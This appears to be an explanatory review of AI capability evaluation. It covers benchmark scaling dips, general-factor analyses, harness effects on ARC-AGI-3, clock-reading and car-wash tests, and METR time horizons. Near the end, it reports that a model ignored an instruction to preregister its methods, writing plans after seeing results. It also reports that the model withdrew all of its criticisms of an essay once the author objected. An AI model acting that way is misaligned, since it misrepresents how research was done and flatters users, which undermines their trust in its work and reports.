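Random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a set of a million most likely contains none. Every solution passes through a nearly finished board, but the network was never trained on such a board written out as a starting point. A thousand times as much data from the same source would include about 300 boards within 20 moves of completion, but it would still almost certainly not include the one-move board, because there are more than 10 trillion possible boards. Adding easy boards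 on purpose would fill this gap far more efficiently, and is an example of what Gans means by regularity.

Bhatia notes that the network reverses the pattern seen in human learners, who solve easy puzzles before hard ones. His result shows that a network can perform almost perfectly on average and still be confidently wrong on trivial cases. It doesn't show how often this happens in large language models, which train on far more varied data and may have related skills they can use instead.

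### Flat scores on knowledge tests

Some abilities have appeared not to improve with scale. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested two families of open models, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). On 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, while loss fell by 31%. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concluded that these models gain little on knowledge tasks beyond 1–2 billion parameters.

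He treats the MMLU questions as tests of knowledge, although high-school and college mathematics also require reasoning. His suggestion that the larger models learned to give wrong answers more confidently is also doubtful. Loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. If these figures are for the answer letter and use natural logarithms, giving each of the four letters a 25% chance would produce a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, which is lower than the largest model's. The models may just have been learning that the answer should be one of four letters.

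The flat line does not apply to current models. Marín ran his experiments in January 2024, and he says that newer systems are considerably more complex. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and found that MMLU accuracy was flat among the smaller ones and then climbed. They describe models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP as small. Marín's largest Pythia model was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for that model, which places it on the flat part of the curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reach 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

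Wu and Lo also found that performance on easy and hard questions changed even while the average stayed flat. As small models grew, their performance on the easiest questions rose and then fell, while their performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. These changes roughly cancelled out until the models were large enough to improve on both.

### When larger models do worse

Performance can decline temporarily when a model learns a shallow cue before the right rule. One of Wu and Lo's hardest questions asks what heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't". A model that associates heat with flowing from hot to cold but ignores the negation does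 worse on this question than one that guesses.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another case, called hindsight neglect. The model sees examples of bets whose expected value happened to agree with their outcome. It then has to judge from expected value whether a new bet was worth taking, when that bet was either sensible but lost or foolish but won. In experiments published in 2023, models started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² FLOP. When other researchers ran such tests on larger models, many of the declines reversed.

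Larger models sometimes do worse on ordinary tests too. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open models from four families that answer questions about images. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons on particular types of question (3.6%), a smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than a larger one from the same family. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 beat the 27-billion version by 39 percentage points on 71 questions about basic economics.

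Most of these cases look like dips in scores that otherwise rise with model size. The larger model was ahead in about three-quarters of all comparisons, and when Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in a family, the smaller one won by five or more in just 9 of 666 cases. With so many comparisons, some dips will also occur by chance. Models in the same family can differ in training data and in the component that processes images, so even a real dip may not be caused by size.

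Some of these failures come from the prompt. Saxena and colleagues first asked for answers without reasoning. When they told the models to work step by step, only 96 of the 375 cases remained and 101 reversed, although this was partly because the smaller models became less accurate.

Hakim (2026) found in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that giving shorter answers helped larger models on text questions. From 1,485 problems, he selected 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters had beaten those with more than 70 billion. He gave these problems to seven models and told them to be brief. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40% to about 67%, and the smaller models' lead shrank from 44 points to 15. The larger models moved ahead on school mathematics and science questions, but remained almost as far behind on a reading-comprehension test.

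Hakim's selection of problems probably exaggerates the effect. He chose problems that large models tended to fail under the original wording, so almost any new wording might have raised their scores, and he did not test a new wording that kept the answers the same length. Still, the school mathematics problems require a numerical answer, which is hard to guess, so a model that solves one when told to be brief must have had much of the necessary ability already.

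Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between how models perform at first and how well developers can get them to perform. Before post-training, models with more compute often scored lower than models with less, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. At the same pretraining compute, the best scores on hard mathematics also kept rising from one period to the next, while those on four of the other five benchmarks hardly changed. Developers can therefore change a model's relative strengths and weaknesses without scaling up pretraining.

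## Do models that do better on one test do better on all?

Models that do better on one test usually do better on others too. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was only slightly lower for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for tests from the same category (0.79).

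Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. The models with scores on METR's tests range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models released so many years apart in the same order. Epoch AI also required only five models in common for each pair of tests, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

### Finding a general factor

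A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904, after observing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

One way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis, which combines the test scores into weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Here is an invented example with four models and three tests:

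| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Vision | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 8 | −2.4 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | −0.6 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 12 | 2.4 | 0 |

The calculation starts by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by the test's standard deviation, so that all three tests count equally. The first component gives the tests nearly equal weights (0.57, 0.57 and 0.60) and accounts for 93% of the variance. It places A at the bottom, D at the top, and B and C tied between them. The second component, the difference between mathematics and coding, accounts for the other 7% and separates B from C.

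The 93% means that the models rank in much the same order on every test. Like any strong correlation, it does not show that a model is equally good at everything, or that its strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's. For example, if most people would score 90 on the vision test, all four models are far worse than people at vision.

This method cannot detect a weakness that all models share, however severe, because it subtracts each test's average. For example, adding 80 points to every vision score would not change either component.

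If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance across K tests is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. As the correlation approaches zero, that share approaches 25%. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes the variation unique to each test, so its percentages are not directly comparable with these.

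### One large component and one small one

On the tests researchers have used, language models that do better on one test tend to do better on the others, and this tendency is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–50% in human studies. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 for people.

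These tests were less varied than a full set of human intelligence tests. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Three of the knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which is nearly the same as counting one test three times. Longer tests also give more reliable scores, which raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) or achievement (expertise acquired in training).

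*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an Epoch AI analysis that included tests of computer use and video understanding, found a smaller first component. It accounts for about half of the variance, and all its weights are positive. The second component is only borderline significant, meaning that it is about as large as the biggest second components found in random data of the same shape.

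This second component gives positive weights to tests in which models carry out a series of actions, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weights to VideoMME, a test of video understanding (−0.35), and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems (−0.26). Two models with the same general score can therefore be good at different things. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models. The analyst's colleague named it "Claudiness" only after seeing these results. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with Anthropic's focus on coding and other agentic work.

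### Has the general factor weakened?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that models' abilities rose together until early 2024 and have since begun to diverge. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering February 2019 to December 2025, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. To compare periods, he used the 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

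| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The other three models were older. Krakauer attributes the decline to laboratories beginning to specialise, after all of them had been training larger models on more data. Some built models that reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on code or tool use.

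When Krakauer pooled the 19 models that also had GPQA scores, instead of separating them by period, the first component still accounted for about 90% of the variance. Part of this reflects newer models beating older ones at everything, so he fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date and analysed the differences from that line. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between tests remained positive. Models that do well for their release date in one subject therefore tend to do so in the others.

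The evidence for a decline is much weaker. If scores follow a bell curve, even four unrelated tests would give a first component of about 60% on average with only four models. The 64% in the last period is hardly higher. A correlation of 0.43 between two tests, calculated from four models, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer says this group is too small for a statistical test and calls its apparent second factor suggestive. The first component was significant in all seven analyses he could test, and the second was significant in none.

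The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, could also be due to chance. If 0.90 and 0.73 were single correlations from groups of eight and seven models, a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time even if both groups had the same true correlation.

A real fall in correlation would still not prove that models had become more specialised, because correlations also shrink when the models being compared are closer in overall ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a test-specific part with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 across the models, any two tests correlate at 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the first principal component of four tests explains 92.5% of the variance. If the spread in general ability is a third as wide in a later group of models, its variance is 1. The correlation then drops to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the first component's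 share to 62.5%, though the test-specific parts vary no more than before.

Those figures are close to the first and last percentages in Krakauer's comparison. His first period lasted 13 months and included models as different as Llama 2 70B Chat, which scored 0 on his 0-to-100 scale of general ability, and GPT-4, which scored 58. He argues that the time trend cannot explain the decline because models within a period appeared only months apart. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and quality, so even short periods can differ in their range of ability.

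Saturation narrows the range further. Krakauer's fitted curve for MMLU levels off at 94%, and the practical maximum can be much lower if a test contains errors. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific programming benchmark, found defects in the test. The strongest 2026 models had scored 56–60% on it, close enough that a few faulty questions could change their ranking.

Krakauer also infers that, apart from the general factor, gains in one ability come at the expense of another. After he removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. However, removing the component itself creates negative correlations. If the five tests have equal weights in the first component, what remains of each model's five standardised scores must add up to zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one on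 another. If the remainders also vary by the same amount on every test, their average correlation is exactly −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25.

This average combines very different results for different pairs of tests. The remainders for competition mathematics and GPQA had a correlation of 0.59, while those for school mathematics and GPQA had one of −0.80. This suggests that some models were better at hard reasoning, and others at routine problems, than their general level would predict. A model can have such a relative strength without having become worse at anything else.

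The general factor still appears in a larger and more recent data set. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It had complete scores on 12 tests for 89 models, some at more than one reasoning setting, which made 96 configurations in all. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and only one factor was larger than chance would produce.

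The leaderboard includes both strong and weak models, which raises the correlations between tests, so the best models could still have diverged from one another. In a three-factor version of the analysis, adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

### Coding and science across laboratories

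Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, asks whether progress in coding and progress in science reinforce each other. He compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software problems, with scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Across 34 models that 10 laboratories released between June 2024 and March 2026, the correlation was 0.72. The line that best fits the scores is:

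GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

On average, a model 10 points ahead on SWE-bench, a coding test, is about 5 points ahead on GPQA, a science test. Individual models vary widely, and the 95% prediction interval extends 16 points above and below the GPQA score predicted from SWE-bench. Google's main models scored an average of 5.5 points above their predicted GPQA scores. Anthropic's scored 6.9 points below, which fits the emphasis on agentic work that Epoch AI found in Claude.

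Amin calls the two capabilities cooperative, but the correlation does not show that improving one improves the other. Each laboratory may have worked on coding and science separately, which would also raise both scores from release to release. He estimates that each additional point on SWE-bench went with 1.15 points on GPQA at Google and 0.23 at DeepSeek, but he had only four to ten releases per laboratory.

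He also interprets changes between models as shifts in a laboratory's priorities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line and Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3.4 above it, which he describes as a turn towards coding followed by a recovery. But Anthropic sells Sonnet and Opus side by side as separate product lines, so the difference between them need not be a change over time. The balance also depends on how much computation a model uses to answer. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points towards science when it used more, with no further training.

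Most of the scores in Amin's data come from the laboratories that built the models. The five best coding models scored within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench, while their GPQA scores differed by up to 9.1 points. The coding scores were too close to tell whether the best coder was also the best at science.

### What do the factors measure?

A general factor could reflect a shared ability, but it could also reflect model size, similar training or overlap between tests. Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

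In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in one public leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size. In Zhu's summary of the results, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone would predict. Kearns therefore proposed a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, together with measurement error, determine the scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on tests left out of the fit more accurately than methods based only on scaling laws.

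The choice of models also affects the result. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on the same public leaderboard. Many were modified copies of a few original models, so the list contains far fewer independent observations than entries. Who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. The analysis supported a general factor alongside separate factors for each benchmark, but some questions remained related after accounting for these factors, perhaps because the questions overlapped.

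Smaller factors depend even more on which models are in the sample. *BenchScope* (2026) applied principal component analysis to the individual problems within coding benchmarks, and only the first two components reappeared across different subsets of models. On one benchmark, the second component separated models specialised for code from general-purpose ones, a distinction that can appear only if the sample includes both kinds.

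A strong factor may also mean that the tests are redundant. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The paper took this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. This overlap was part of the reason the researchers developed tests of more basic cognitive tasks.

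A factor that reflects something real should also help predict scores on a test not used to calculate it. Zhu checked this with four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use, predicting each from the other 11 tests in the set. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors. A single number therefore predicts much of a model's performance on this kind of work, although including the other three work-related benchmarks among the 11 tests made prediction easier.

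Even when scores on some tests accurately predict scores on others, the reason is unclear. Epoch AI describes two possible causes, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both cases produce a large first component, but an ability that nobody works on would improve in the deep case and stay behind in the contingent case.

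Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for and check whether scores on it followed the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

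The same uncertainty exists within a single field. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) considers models that developers have trained on examples of SWE-bench solutions. Their scores may rise because they have become better at programming in general or only at problems that resemble SWE-bench, and it is often impossible to tell which from the benchmark alone. Researchers would have to test the same models on other kinds of programming to find out.

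## Have the gaps to human performance closed?

Some of the failures that made language models' unevenness famous have disappeared, but others persist in models from 2026. How a gap closed matters as much as whether it did. If general progress closed it, other gaps should also close without targeted work, but if the developer trained the model on the failing task or gave it a tool that does the task, the improvement may be limited to that task.

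### Letters and clocks

A literate person can count the r's in a word by checking each letter. A language model receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, so its input doesn't directly show the spelling. In Karpathy's 2024 example of this kind of error, a model found only two r's in "barrier". In Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, an interview from after the olympiad results, the interviewer remarks that OpenAI had been able to say only a couple of weeks earlier that ChatGPT could count the three r's in "strawberry". Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, an essay sceptical of AI, also treats this error as fixed.

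Neither source explains how the letter-counting failure was fixed. A model could have memorised the answer for one famous word, learned to spell words out before counting, or called a program that counts letters. Asking it to count letters in random strings, with tools switched off, would show whether it had memorised the answer or learned to spell words out, because only spelling out would work on new strings.

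The cause is clearer in a case R&D World describes. A user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it seconds later. It gave the time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the voice model had no tool to start a timer and that a fix might take another year. Adding a timer would close this gap for users without improving the model's other abilities.

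Weakness at reading analog clocks is harder to fix with a simple tool, because the model has to interpret a picture. ClockBench, which tests this skill, appeared in 2025.

| Results | Best model | Best score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Later leaderboard, undated | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| Stanford's AI Index, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.1% | 90.1% |

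The gap to human performance has shrunk from about 76 percentage points to 40. The rows are not strictly comparable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.9% on the later leaderboard, and none covers models released after spring 2026. The first row comes from The Decoder, the second from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, and the scores in the third from R&D World. Agarwal (2026) names the leading model and gives its score as 50.6%.

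More reasoning did not help on the undated leaderboard. The version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length scored 14.4%, far below the version in the table, and GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version but 11.1% at a high reasoning setting. This may be because the models misread the clock hands early on, and longer reasoning from that misreading still gives the wrong time. IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Technical University of Madrid, divides the task into finding the hands, judging their orientation and translating that into a time.

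ClockBench's creators keep the full set of questions private, as The Decoder explains, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Developers can still train models on other clocks. In March 2026, researchers reported substantial gains from training models on real-world photographs of clocks that people had labelled with the time. It is unknown whether OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.4, so the rise could reflect better vision in general or training on clocks.

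### Abstract puzzles

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and Gemini 3 Pro, also released in 2025, scored 31.1%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of these environments, but the best score by a leading model at release was 0.5%.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this Anthropic model had reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 by 24 July. The same model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Anyone using only ARC-AGI-1 would have concluded that the gap in abstract reasoning had closed.

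The next large rise depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for Astra, both dated 3 September. The model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

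Since the model and the date were the same, the 37-point difference comes from the surrounding software. People presumably don't need such software to keep track of what they have tried. But for a user with access to OpenAI's software, the gap on this test has practically closed. The rise from 30.2% to 62.7% is harder to explain, because it compares models from two companies and outsiders do not know how much either company trained on similar environments.

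### The car wash

Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones on the car-wash question. Wunderlich asked 53 models the question once, then asked each ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model. Another 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about the same rate as people, 71.5% of whom said "drive", but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong all ten times.

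The original post appeared on 15 February 2026 and Wunderlich published his results four days later, so the five successful models almost certainly had not trained on the viral question. Later successes are harder to interpret because the question and its answer had spread across the web by then.

A model can also give the right answer for a reason unrelated to the car having to be there. Perplexity's Sonar model passed Wunderlich's first test by arguing that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded "walk" each time.

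Li and colleagues tested for this by pairing each question with one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model that always recommends driving gets the first question right and the second wrong. They defined selectivity as:

S = P(cautious action when the requirement applies) − P(cautious action when it does not)

The cautious action is the one that would satisfy the requirement, such as driving. Perfect selectivity is 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs covering several kinds of requirement and ran them on ten models in July 2026. The table shows the results for four of the models, in percentages.

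| | Cautious when required | Cautious when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the ordinary questions but ranked fourth of the ten models on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, by less than a point. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose the questions.

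The models chose the required action 73% of the time on the 16 pairs most like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on these pairs, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. The ten models do not include GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Fable models, so these results do not show whether the newest systems still make this mistake.

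A separate experiment shows how a model can reach the right answer without the right reason. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using models whose probabilities they could inspect. Six of the seven models said "walk" at short distances and switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, said "drive" throughout. But it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the need for the car easily outweighed that preference.

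The wording around the question can also change the answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) investigates which layer of a job-interview assistant's prompt made it answer "drive" when the standalone models its developers tried all said "walk". Li and colleagues' results suggest caution about trying to fix such errors through prompting. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for success before answering raised its score on an earlier set of questions by 9 points, but on the paired questions it mainly made the model choose the cautious action more often when there was no need. One of 12 planned comparisons of prompts and models showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of 4 points.

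### People and models on one index

Individual failures are weak evidence about broad areas of ability. In September 2026, researchers published an extension of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index that replaces the single scale with four and adds nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. One scale could not have represented both people and models, since most people do well on puzzles but score near chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the reverse.

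The method gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each test has a difficulty b, four weights a₁ to a₄ for how much it draws on each ability, and a score g that guessing would achieve. The expected score is:

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

On a test with four answer options, g is 0.25, and someone whose weighted abilities exactly equal the difficulty should score 0.625. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. The index may therefore understate how much one severe weakness limits performance.

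Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit them equally well. To get a consistent answer, the researchers added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as less qualified people on every ability, and they favoured solutions in which each new model in a family was better than the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs of the calculation produced the same four abilities, which the researchers named after the tests that draw on them most.

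- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The best models are above every human tier. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6% and experts 81.2%.
- **Abstract puzzles.** The best models are probably above average people and roughly level with skilled generalists, but below experts. If the recent trend continues, they will match experts by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028.
- **Long practical tasks on a computer.** The best models were reaching the level of skilled generalists in late August 2026. The trend puts them above committees of experts by mid-2027.
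- **Older question-answering tests.** People lead, but nobody has run the current leading models on the tests that define this ability, so the lead means little.

These results come from six of the ten runs. In the other four, the human tiers are much lower on practical tasks, so models would soon pass all of them, and somewhat higher on puzzles, so the best models would still be below average people. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the 6–4 split doesn't mean the majority's results are 60% likely to be right. Even in those six runs, the 95% intervals for some crossing dates extend to 2035.

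The order of the scores is enough to show that models lead experts on a science test. But forecasting when models will pass human performance also requires assuming that abilities will keep rising at a steady rate on the index's scale, and Lewis's criticism of such scales casts doubt on that assumption. The researchers made the forecasts just before the ARC Prize Foundation published Astra's results.

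They also warn against reading too much into the scientific lead. On their scale, every model since 2023 has been above the human baselines, which suggests that the tests reward breadth of recall. R&D World's account of the April 2026 AI Index supports this. On questions that require working with scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for PhD-level experts, and the best systems scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers. Newer models may have done better, but at that time models were ahead of humans at answering science questions and far behind at tasks closer to research.

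### Do weaker domains keep pace?

Areas can also be compared by METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics, science questions and software ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

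If two areas have the same doubling time T, and one has a horizon R times longer than the other, the weaker area is behind by:

lag = T × log₂ R

With R = 50 and a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 23 months, consistent with METR's estimate of roughly two years. As long as both keep doubling at this rate, the lag and the ratio stay the same while the difference in minutes grows. If both speed up equally, the lag shortens but the ratio does not change. The lag matters most to a user waiting for a model to do a particular job. If it stays constant, models will eventually reach any given level in each weak area.

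Self-driving did not fit this pattern of equal growth. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time, so the ratio between the two becomes 16 times larger. METR used a different method for the driving data, but the difference in growth is too large for small measurement errors to explain.

Only one of the domains METR studied, computer use, had short horizons, and METR said it did not know whether such areas would catch up or stagnate. OSWorld is one of the computer-use tests, and its developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better software might fix without improving the model's reasoning. METR also noted that researchers may build tests in areas where they expect progress, which would leave out areas where progress is slow.

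METR's later pages keep the general conclusion. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) repeated that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and gave a 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of under 2 hours to over 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, still describes similar exponential trends at different levels. The horizon for software was roughly 100 minutes in March 2025. If computer use stays two years behind, it will reach that level in about March 2027, and reaching it sooner would be evidence that it is catching up.

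### Taste and judgment

By late 2026, some users found that the remaining gaps no longer showed up as simple errors. In November, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick described some ambitious projects he had given to Claude Fable 5.2, to which he had early access. He writes that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these weaknesses have become harder to describe, a state he calls "Jagged AGI".

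One project was to recreate a 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as an enjoyable website. The model researched 35 major works, wrote the site, and had other AI agents check its facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which he called a brutal slog. The second was a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model gave confident readings that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own.

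For another project, the model chose a question about entrepreneurship, found data and wrote a paper. It estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first reading, Mollick judged the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

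The paper's length is a failure of judgment, but the model also failed to follow a clear instruction, which matters more for whether the findings can be trusted. Mollick had asked it to preregister its methods, meaning to record them publicly before seeing the results. It kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results were in. Mollick adds that no human had fully checked the results.

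All this evidence comes from one user, Mollick, who had early access to the model, chose the projects and judged the output himself. He did not compare it with the work of people doing the same tasks. He also stopped a project to launch a business too early to tell whether the model could run one. He admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a lack of taste from a poor description of what he wanted. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it. He quotes Mollick wondering "a bit anxiously" how long this phase will last, which suggests that Mollick does not regard the remaining gaps as permanent.

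The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* argues that taste requires rejecting most things, while companies profit from assistants that accommodate everyone. The writer sent the essay to Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and withdrew all five when he objected. This fits his argument, but the model would also have been right to withdraw the criticisms if they were bad, and only he judged whether they were. His argument also rests on commercial incentives, so it doesn't rule out a company building a more opinionated model for customers who want one. Experimental History claims that the gap in such abilities is as big as it was in 2022. Without a measure of taste, that claim is as hard to test as Mollick's impression of progress.

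### Which failures people notice

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often models fail, because critics keep looking for new ones while developers fix the well-known ones. Suppose people find 1,000 everyday tasks easy, a model fails 100 of them, and critics publicise 10. If the developer fixes only those 10, every famous example now works, but the failure rate has fallen only from 10% to 9%. If general progress instead halves the failures to 50, critics can still find 10 new ones, and the public list is as long as before.

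Researchers face a version of this problem even when they don't mean to mislead. Lampinen (2026), in *Setting your own homework*, compares a scientist choosing how to test a favoured theory to a child who sets their own homework and may be tempted to make it easy. Someone who expects gaps to close can choose a test on which models are improving fast, and someone who expects them to persist can choose puzzles that models are known to fail.

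Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fixing each batch of questions before running any model on it, and by using human ratings to decide which questions to keep. But they chose the type of question because models had failed a famous example of it. To estimate how often models fail at ordinary work, researchers would need to sample from the tasks people do, without first checking which ones are hard for models.

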